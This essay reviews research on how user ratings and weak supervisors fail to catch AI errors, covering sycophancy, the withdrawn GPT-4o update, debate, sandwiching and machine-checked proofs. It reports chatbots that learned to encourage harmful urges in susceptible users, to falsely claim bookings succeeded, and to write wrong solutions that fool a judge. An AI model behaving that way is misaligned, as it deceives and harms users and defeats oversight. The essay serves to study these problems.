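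Suppose a model gives a convincing wrong answer 10% of the time and the right one otherwise, and the wrong answer scores 0.5 higher, as in the earlier example with a detection rate of 0.1. Training raises the share of wrong answers to 15% with β = 1 and to 58% with β = 5, even though the ratings are the same. Training has fewer mistakes to amplify in a more accurate model. If the model started out giving the wrong answer only once in a thousand times, the stronger training would raise its share to just 1.2%.

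Shapira and colleagues also used their questions with suggested wrong answers to test a related method, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks the best. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the user on questions where agreeing scored higher on average, and reduced it where correcting the user scored higher. An average over all the questions could therefore hide that a model had become less truthful on some of them.

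One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. This could work well for common misconceptions, but the developer still needs somebody who can check which beliefs are false.

### When a model can tell its users apart

A small group of poor judges can influence a model even when most users judge well. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement and the rest rewarded sensible advice, the chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and continued to advise everyone else properly.

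An invented example shows why. The table gives the share of replies that users approve of.

| What the chatbot does | Susceptible users (2%) | Other users (98%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 40% | 80% | 79.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

If the chatbot has to treat everybody alike, the majority's ratings protect the minority, because encouraging everyone would ruin the chatbot's overall ratings. If it can tell the two groups apart, it gains a point by encouraging only the minority. The gain is small, but the other 98% don't rate the chatbot any lower for it, so their ratings don't discourage it.

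The chatbot doesn't need to identify susceptible users perfectly. With these numbers, encouragement is the better strategy in any group where more than about 58% of users are susceptible. If only 2% of all users are susceptible, the chatbot needs a strong clue to find such a group. A clue that appears in 70% of susceptible users' messages and 1% of other users' messages would be just strong enough.

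Williams and colleagues gave the chatbot a description of each user. The descriptions of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the therapist. The chatbot also learned to target these users when the descriptions differed in other ways. Real users don't come with a description, but a chatbot with access to earlier conversations may have a lot of information about them. It usually has none about a paid rater, so this kind of targeting is mainly a risk of training on users' own ratings.

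A model might be able to tell from the wording of a question alone whether the user would notice an error in the answer. Someone who asks in everyday language whether they can take ibuprofen with a blood thinner is probably not a cardiologist. A model could learn to give careful answers to questions phrased the way doctors phrase them, and reassuring answers to everyone else. This is speculation, because the susceptible users in the therapy experiment rewarded bad advice rather than overlooking mistakes.

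In another experiment, users asked an assistant to book a ticket but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. They tended to rate the assistant lower when it reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

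Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to reveal what the chatbots had learned. The therapy chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same as before training, presumably because the tests contained few of the clues that triggered its bad behaviour. Similar training also made larger models behave badly, but the researchers had picked settings where they expected it to happen. Real users may reward bad answers less consistently than simulated ones.

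### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of user ratings contributing to a problem in a real product. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI, each change in the update, including the extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company hasn't published results for the same update without those ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, considers any use of thumbs-up data "risky".

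The results of OpenAI's standard pre-release evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the new version. The company's user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training, so the trials were likely to miss the same problems as the training data.

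OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and would give more weight to testers' impressions. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when user trials look good.

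The episode shows that users' ratings can favour a model its own developer considers worse. We can learn less from it about errors that users can't see, because people can recognise flattery and still enjoy it. Flattery is also fairly easy for a developer to spot, and OpenAI realised within days that something was wrong. If an update made a model's mistakes about tax more convincing, the users who received them would be satisfied, and the company might never find out. The lack of a known case like this is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

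### Learning from users' conversations

Meta has been cautious about user signals in at least one of its products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers tried to learn from several kinds of user behaviour, including hearts, thumbs and written feedback. They ended up using only thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation, and only to select examples for the model to imitate. Their main reward came from trained annotators.

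Even so, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9% in a week-long trial of version 12. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 higher than the previous version 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues now treat a very high score, or a large disagreement between the two reward models, as a warning. They could discover the problem because Meta wanted engagement, which it can measure in a week. A company that wants correct legal answers has no equivalent measure unless it pays lawyers to check them.

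Other results are more favourable. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that learning from users' written feedback in real conversations improved a model on reasoning and other tasks. Users evidently recognise some mistakes and explain them usefully. However, the improvement may not always come from the feedback. Liu and colleagues found that having a strong model rewrite a weaker model's answer in response to a user's complaint was not necessarily better than having the strong model answer from scratch.

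Whether users can see the result may matter a great deal. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had very small models work for simulated users by day and train each night on the attempts that users seemed happy with. A separate model interpreted the users' reactions. In an online shop, the shoppers knew whether they had got what they wanted, but some were polite when the assistant failed. One asked for a pair of loafers, got nothing, and warmly thanked the assistant for trying. An early version of the interpreting model mistook such thanks for approval, and three of the five assistants that relied on it became almost useless after one night of training.

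A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misclassified far fewer of these reactions, and for two weeks four of five assistants did nearly as well as those trained on true outcomes. Their performance then declined, even though few of the attempts they learned from were failures. Kongsilp could not establish why.

In another experiment, the models handled customer service for an airline and a shop. The customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the agent had done what they asked. The interpreting model read the customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures.

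| Model and source of lessons | Exam tasks completed at the start | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, true outcomes | 23% | 13% |
| Larger model, customers' reactions | 23% | 4% |
| Smaller model, true outcomes | 21% | 13% |
| Smaller model, customers' reactions | 21% | 15% |

Models that learned from true outcomes also got worse overall, perhaps because most of what they learned concerned the airline and they lost other skills. On airline tasks alone, the larger model improved from 28% to 35% when it learned from true outcomes and fell from 25% to 2% when it learned from customers' reactions. There were only three runs of each kind, and the smaller model did no worse with reactions than with true outcomes.

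Before any training, the interpreting model detected clear approval after 30% of failed airline tasks but only 6% of successful ones. Customers may have been less happy when the agent succeeded because some tasks required it to refuse their request. Ratings like these are worse than random because they favour agents that break the rules.

The models in this experiment failed most of their tasks. If customers thank an agent whatever happens, the share of its lessons that come from failed work equals its failure rate, which might be 80% for a weak agent but only 5% for a strong one. Today's best models are therefore much less likely to collapse in this way, though they could still learn from the failures that customers don't see.

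Nobody has yet shown that users of a real product make its model less accurate by approving wrong answers they can't check. The experiments with human judges used small models, and the others used simulated users. A developer could test for this effect by training one model with users' ratings of medical answers and another without them, then asking doctors to compare the accuracy of the two models' answers.

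### Rewards from automatic checks

Automatic checks avoid the need for human ratings in mathematics and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists formal logic, games and factual questions with answers in a database as other areas where they can be used. Because there is no reward model to exploit, a model can cheat only by finding a wrong answer that passes the check.

That can happen often if the check is weak. The reward in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment was already automatic, but training on the two easiest tests produced programs that misled people without being much more accurate. Accuracy rose when the researchers required programs to pass all of the tests, an average of 34 per puzzle. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) finds that realistic bugs in checking programs can lead to high rewards for wrong answers in mathematics and code, and recommends trying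 to break the checker before training begins.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two conflicting sets of findings about how much harm imperfect checks do. In one, training still works well when the checker is wrong up to 20% of the time. In the other, training amplifies cheating, and systematic errors can slow learning or make it collapse. As with human ratings, much may depend on whether the mistakes are random or consistently reward the same wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that in the second case, average reward can rise while real performance falls.

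A check may also cover only part of what a model says. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies training that rewards a model for declaring a program correct, even if the program is wrong, and requires no proof. Showing that a program is wrong requires a counterexample, which can be hard to find. If both responses receive the same reward, a model that finds a counterexample only half the time gets more reward by declaring every program correct. Training can therefore teach a model to overclaim even without a human rater.

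Similarly, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) notes that checks on final answers in mathematics and code can't show whether a model reached them for good reasons. For example, a reward for accurate predictions would encourage circular labels like the one in the designer's notebook.

Still, automatic checks have a major advantage over users' ratings. An expert who thinks of testing for a circular label can write one test that checks millions of notebooks for people who have never heard of the problem. The checking then relies on the judgement of the test's writer, who can be chosen for their expertise, rather than that of whoever happens to ask.

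For other tasks, nobody knows how to write such a test. A program can confirm that the cases cited in a legal letter exist, but not that the advice suits the client. As developers move mathematics and code to automatic rewards, the human ratings they still use will increasingly concern tasks like this. In the earlier example of 9,000 ratings of code and 1,000 of answers about medicines, the average detection rate was 0.73. If tests replace the ratings of code, only the patients' ratings remain, and the average falls to 0.1. The patients judge as well as they did before, but the reward model no longer learns from the programmers what a wrong answer looks like.

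## What scalable oversight assumes about the overseer

Where no program can check an answer, developers can try to make people better at judging it, usually by giving them help from AI. These scalable oversight methods, and the experiments that test them, rely on several assumptions:

- Checking an answer is easier than producing it.
- Help from an AI raises people's accuracy by more than it inflates their confidence.
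- The tasks in the experiments resemble the tasks people bring to AI.
- The overseer makes an effort and has no stake in the answer.
- There is an expert somewhere who can grade the result.

All five assumptions are doubtful when someone asks an AI about a contract because they can't judge contracts themselves. They may be in a hurry, may want to hear that they can sign, and may not know anyone who could check the answer.

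### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching experiments in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Bowman, Hyun and colleagues turned the idea into a research plan in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The researchers pick a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help or anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts grade the result. If it falls short, the researchers improve the method and try again.

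In one of Cotra's examples, people without medical training would try to make a model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical book. The aim is to find a method reliable enough to work the first time non-experts use it, because one day there may be no experts to correct them.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model, and an answer key replaced the experts. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words that participants had five minutes to consult.

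| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |
| People's average confidence, alone | 54% | 38% |
| People's average confidence, with the model | 80% | 75% |

People using the model did better than either the model alone or people alone. Their confidence rose by more than their accuracy on both tasks. They had been underconfident on the story questions, and the model's help brought their confidence close to their accuracy, but on the exam questions they became overconfident. When the participants' combined answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

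The experiment was small, with five participants per task, and the researchers dropped the best one from each group for doing better than the model without help. The participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which could have taught them when to trust the model, though their accuracy hardly improved over time.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these data and offered a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Participants sent the model fewer messages on average about questions they got right (4.5) than about those they got wrong (5.6). But they may have sent more messages simply because those questions were harder, so the pattern doesn't prove the explanation.

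Simple arithmetic supports their suggestion, however. Suppose participants knew the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guessed among the four options on the rest. They would then score 57% alone, which is what they scored. The model was also right 57% of the time when asked directly, without special prompting. If participants had copied its answer whenever they didn't know their own, they would have scored about 76%, almost exactly what they achieved. The close match is partly luck, since the model was probably weaker on questions that people found hard. But the arithmetic shows that participants could have produced these results without catching any of the model's errors on questions they couldn't already answer.

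### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few people could answer from general knowledge. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI answered three-quarters of the questions correctly. The researchers told participants that the AI was right most of the time, but not always.

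In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They made an initial guess, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They could not consult anything else. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the answer the model gave when the researchers asked it directly.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40, the participant noticed a contradiction in the model's replies or worked out the answer from several of them. The other 12 included slips, an outside source and conversations that yielded nothing useful. Participants therefore overcame only about a fifth of the model's errors by questioning it. They also got roughly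 100 of the other 576 questions wrong, all of which the model had originally got right, so they lost more correct answers than they gained.

Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the other half on the questions the model had got wrong, though their overall advantage (73% compared with 69%) could be due to chance. Telling some participants about a possible bonus made no clear difference.

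The second experiment gave people a much better chance to check GPT-4's answers. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, selected for their work on a shorter version of the task, and paid them $17.50 per question. Each person answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated how likely each possible answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and updated their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave final estimates. Half of the freelancers also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer.

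| What people had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer, accepted every time | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, its suggested questions and online research | 73% |
| Online research only | 73% |

After about 16 hours of research each, the participants were no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer without reading it. Reading GPT-4's answer made them more confident in it, and research made them more confident still, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence for what one already thinks. For example, an answer about surgery might correctly describe the disease, the usual operation and its risks, but recommend the wrong operation for the patient. A reader who confirms the correct parts may also become more confident in the recommendation.

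The research had some value, because confidence rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. But a $15 bonus for each correct answer, offered to the last 39 participants, didn't stop them from becoming surer of wrong answers too. GPT-4's suggested questions may have failed to help because many were poor. Experts thought only about 40% were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

The last row of the table describes ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers. Comparing them with the people who did is a fairly direct test of whether checking an answer is easier than working it out. In this case it wasn't, since the two groups were about equally accurate. The ten people's scores also varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing the answers pulled both good and bad participants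 towards GPT-4's own score of 75%, but ten people are too few to establish this, and they were not randomly assigned.

Other kinds of help may work better. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, with various kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. People relied on the fact-checker too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they did better where the fact-checker was right and no worse where it was wrong. But as people became more practised, the evidence stopped helping them, and the kinds of help that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate.

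### How a debate works

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates between AI models about short stories as follows:

1. The judge sees a question about a story and two possible answers, but not the story.
2. Two copies of a model, both of which can read the story, each receive one answer to defend.
3. Each writes an argument of up to 150 words without seeing what the other is writing. A program marks any quotation that matches the story exactly, and the judge's instructions are to trust only marked quotations.
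4. The debaters read each other's arguments and reply, for three rounds in total.
5. The judge reads the whole exchange and states how confident they are in each answer.

Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model arguing for an answer that is wrong half the time. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and answers.

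A dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that refutes its answer, but in a debate the opponent can quote it. When the researchers made debaters more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, because persuasion helped the honest side more. Making consultants more persuasive made the judges less accurate. In this experiment, checking was easier than doing the task, since judges who read at most 900 words of argument did about as well as people who had read the whole story.

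Much of this depends on the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to know. Debaters arguing about a lease could also quote it, which might be enough to expose a one-sided clause. But whether a court would enforce the clause depends on other cases, and a tenant who can't interpret them may not know which debater to believe.

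Two later studies tested debate on beliefs about the real world.

| Study | Subject | Before help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | A story the judge could not read | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known science and technology | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Debate improved the accuracy of both groups by about 7 points. Consultancy made the judges with mainstream views less accurate. When judges in either group started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only about half kept it. Judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, but less so after debate.

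Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both debaters. They chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged.

That improvement may not mean the debates helped, because each question had two possible answers, and judges who ignored the debate and guessed again would have risen from 41% to about 50%. We infer from the percentages that about 92 people judged these debates, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so we can't be confident that they did better than guessing. However, judges' confidence did help predict whether they were right. Across this group and another that read the same kind of debate,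 judges who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65% accuracy.

Debate may have helped less in the later studies because their judges had to weigh claims about the world instead of deciding which side had the better quotation. The studies also used different judges, debaters and questions, so the table can't show which difference was responsible. Khan and colleagues trained their judges for weeks and kept the best 21 of 30, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions.

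Consultancy is also an easy method to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, whereas an AI in ordinary use gives its best answer. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than people who were only shown a leading model's answer. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge who is right 88% of the time would do better to accept all of its answers.

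The gap in ability between overseer and system may matter too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an analysis of four games that set weaker overseers against stronger systems. Debate did best for a given gap, but overseers won less often in all four games as the systems became stronger.

### How users differ from participants

A participant in one of these experiments only has to decide what is true, while a user usually wants to get something done and has to interrupt that work to check. Chatbots often carry a notice that they can make mistakes, and Recchia and colleagues told their participants about as much. But the researchers had hired those participants to look for errors, and the participants expected errors in the questions in front of them.

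Even realistic studies may allow more time than people would take at work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a study of AI help with court cases in which the defendant never responded. Participants had up to ten minutes per case because they were inexperienced, whereas court staff typically spend about four.

Nobody pays users for accuracy, but this may matter less than it seems. Bowman and colleagues didn't pay their participants for correct answers either, and people in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment grew more confident in wrong answers despite the bonus. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine has a stronger reason to be right than a $15 bonus, but may also have a reason to prefer one answer. A tenant who needs the deposit back will probably look harder for flaws in an answer that favours the landlord. The COVID-19 judges had strong beliefs,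 but they wouldn't have lost money if the other side was right.

The tasks also differ. In nearly all of these experiments, participants knew that one of a few listed answers was correct, so a good reason to reject one was also a reason to choose another. The designer who received a flawed notebook had no second notebook to compare it with, so to reject it they would have had to notice that something was wrong without knowing what a correct one looked like. A debate could help if the opposing model pointed out the circular label, but the designer would still have to decide whether the objection was serious.

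Users seldom find out how well they did. Bowman and colleagues had an answer key, so they could tell their participants the right answer, but no researcher will correct the tenant who wrongly gives up the deposit.

### Training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels

Weak-to-strong training is designed for a supervisor who will make mistakes. The developer trains a stronger model on labels from a weaker model, which stands in for a person. The developer hopes the stronger model will become better than its supervisor, because it already has much of the ability it needs and the labels only have to show it which task to do.

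Whether a stronger model can learn to recognize right answers from a weaker supervisor's labels depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose a supervisor judges 10,000 answers about medicines and gets 30% of them wrong. If the mistakes are random, no pattern predicts them, so the best rule the model can learn is to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the supervisor instead approves every reassuring answer and rejects the rest, the model can match all 10,000 labels by learning what the supervisor finds reassuring. A more capable model may learn this rule more easily.

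Some errors in users' ratings are careless clicks, and others come from a shared preference for convincing wrong answers. A strong model might learn to ignore the careless clicks, but probably not the shared preference. Nobody has measured how much of the error in real users' ratings comes from each.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied a related method in which a weaker AI judge rewards a stronger model. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a smaller Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. As training went on, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the stronger model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

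They then added a critic, which was rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. On tasks without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy begins to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

The critic could mislead the judge too. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. They think debate training probably leads the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The researchers could spot this because they knew the right answers to the mathematics problems.

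### What developers can do that users cannot

Developers can oversee training well even when users check answers poorly. A developer can choose which questions to ask, hire specialists to judge the answers, and give them days instead of minutes. NVIDIA's requirement that raters of scientific answers have relevant degrees is a modest example. If patients can't judge advice about blood thinners, the developer can leave out their ratings and pay cardiologists to judge it instead.

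Jain and colleagues show that people without specialist knowledge can improve on an AI fact-checker's accuracy when the work is organised well. The AI judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average person and 80.6% for the majority view of several people. But on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, people were right 71% of the time and the AI 61%. Using human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing people the evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3%.

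A single user can do little of this. They have one opinion, no set of known answers, and no way to find out whether the AI is less reliable when it sounds unsure.

Developers can also benefit from a judge who would be of little use to someone acting alone. Suppose again that an AI is right 95% of the time, and that a judge who reads debates is right 88% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. Out of 100 answers, the judge will reject about 4 of the 5 wrong ones and 11 of the 95 right ones. A patient who followed the judge would be wrong more often than one who trusted the AI. But a developer, unlike the patient, doesn't need an answer to every question. The developer can discard the 16 or so rejected answers, or send them to a specialist, and train on the rest, of which fewer than 1% would be wrong.

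The developer can also estimate how accurate a model is without examining every answer. If doctors carefully check 1,000 randomly chosen medical answers and find mistakes in 10%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. A large company can afford this check, which is much more informative than a million thumbs-up ratings.

Rare mistakes are harder to find by sampling. If a dangerous error occurs once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time. At ten million answers a day, the error would still happen 1,000 times. Developers can search for such errors deliberately, but they need some idea of where to look.

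### When the experts run out

All of this depends on specialists who can recognise a mistake. If 10% of the sampled answers contain errors and doctors notice only 40% of them, they will find mistakes in just 4% of the answers. As models improve, the errors that remain will increasingly be those that doctors miss. Sandwiching has the same limit, since it needs experts who know more than the model. Bowman and colleagues used 90% as their estimate of how experts would score on their exam questions, and leading models have already passed that score.

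Specialists will also find it harder to interpret a disagreement with a model. Suppose a doctor answers 85% of a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly, a model answers 95% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the model is right 77% of the time. A doctor who always defers to the model will be right more often than one who never does, but will not correct any of the model's mistakes. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the same difficulty by asking what a person should do when a system trained with scalable oversight seems to be misbehaving.

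For some work there may be no agreed standard even now. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes 50 people with advanced training who compared ideas for AI research. An AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other. The figure is imprecise because the experts compared only ten pairs of ideas, and agreement doesn't show that anybody was right. Still, if a developer hired one of these experts to grade a model's ideas, the grades would depend a good deal on that expert's taste.

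Research on oversight can itself lack an expert. Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements for their debates themselves, and they list the lack of verification by specialists as a limitation of the study. Tools such as proof checkers and AI critics may let people supervise work beyond their own knowledge, but somebody still has to test whether the tools work, and the easiest tests use questions whose answers people already know.

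Like a colleague who reviews someone's work, a specialist may lack information that only the user has. Suppose a tenant has an email in which the landlord promised to repair the roof, but never mentions it. A lawyer hired to grade an AI's review of the lease won't know about the promise, and may approve a review that leads the tenant to sign a lease that omits it.

Developers could learn about such failures from users only if users notice and report them, and these failures are much harder to notice than the flattery in the GPT-4o update. A tenant who discovers the missing promise two winters later is more likely to blame the landlord than the AI. By then the conversation may be gone, and a model trained on the tenant's thumbs-up may have replaced the one that reviewed the lease.

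## Ways to make answers checkable by the people who ask

The tenant might have caught the mistake if the AI had listed every repair the lease required of the landlord. Someone who can't judge a lease can still notice that the roof is missing from a short list. Other remedies have a machine check the answer, require the model to flag gaps in its knowledge, or bring in a person who can judge the answer.

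### Explanations that help people check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. One of its examples is a maze. If an AI reports only that the maze has a way out, people have to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws the route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

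Most explanations that researchers have tested do not help people check the AI's answer. For example, an AI that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might list the factors that influenced it most, such as age and previous arrests. The list describes how the AI reached its prediction but gives a judge no way to check whether it is right.

Fok and Weld compared 29 experiments to see when people with AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. People with AI did better than both in all five experiments where the explanation let them check the AI's answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, they also did better than both when shown the AI's answer and its confidence without an explanation.

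The pattern is striking, but one of the five is Bowman and colleagues' experiment, whose participants may have copied the model's answers when they didn't know the answer themselves. Copying like this can let people and an AI do better together than either does alone, even if nobody checks anything.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea more directly by varying how much effort the task and the explanation required. When the task was hard, people used the explanations and relied less on wrong answers. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when people could earn a larger bonus. This fits the model of delegation described earlier, in which people check only when checking is worth the effort.

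By contrast, the $15 bonus in Recchia and colleagues' experiment didn't stop people from becoming surer of wrong answers about surgery and law. A bonus can motivate people to look harder, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to recognise a mistake in those subjects, whereas anyone can see when a line crosses a wall.

For the same reason, making checks easier mainly helps experts. The expert in the earlier example stopped checking an AI that was right 95% of the time because a check took 10 units of effort and was worth only 6. If a tool cuts the effort to 3 units, the expert starts checking again, and undetected errors fall from 5% of answers to 1%. Even if checking took no effort, a novice who catches a tenth of errors would reduce them only from 5% to 4.5%.

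To help novices, a tool has to replace a judgement they can't make with one they can. Back-translation did this for doctors who couldn't read Chinese. Similarly, an agent that predicts staff departures could name ten people it had counted as having left. A manager who knew that two of them still worked there would know that something was wrong without reading any code.

Some answers are easier to make checkable than others. An AI can prove that a maze has a way out by drawing the route, but it has no equally simple way to show that there is none. Similarly, it can quote an unusual clause in a contract, but no quotation can show that the rest of the contract is normal.

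### Sources that people may not open

A link to a source should make an answer easier to check if people follow it. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight AI users, a survey of 1,000 more, and an experiment with 5,151. The interviewees wanted sources, but one admitted skipping them when in a hurry, and some had received links to websites that didn't exist. They preferred to see the relevant excerpt beside the claim, which takes less effort to check than a link to a long page.

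In the survey, 95% of people were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. The experiment suggests that many of them were mistaken. Each participant saw a screenshot of one answer and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.78 for right answers and 3.63 for wrong ones. One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose for a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high.

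Showing source icons under an answer did not reliably change people's ratings of its accuracy, compared with showing neither icons nor a confidence label. Participants saw screenshots and could not open the sources, so the experiment tested the effect of seeing the icons, not of reading the sources. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which checking the sources helped people tell when to rely on an AI, though some over-reliance remained.

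### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a program can do almost all the checking if somebody writes the claim and the argument precisely enough. Lean is a programming language designed for this. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, earlier results and a few basic assumptions called axioms. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that similar tools can verify compilers, operating systems and cryptographic software.

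Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took more than a year to repair, and the published proof ran to 129 pages. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a version of the proof in Lean in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. That version has about 13 million lines, too many for anyone to read.

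Readers don't need to read a proof that Lean has checked, but they do need to confirm that the theorem stated in the code is the one they care about. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that means reading about one line. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of a mistake in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena blog. A version that lets *a*, *b* and *c* be zero looks like Fermat's theorem but is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, which would expose the mistake. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If somebody accidentally required *n* to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, Lean would accept a very short proof, because no number meets both conditions.

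Readers also have to trust the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a tiny bogus proof. Anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen a suspicious extra one. Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and it passed two independent external checkers.

Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, so he compiled the code himself on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand*, he also had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, then inspected the 100 or so it found. Checks like these take skill with Lean but little number theory, so many more people can do them than could have reviewed Wiles's argument.

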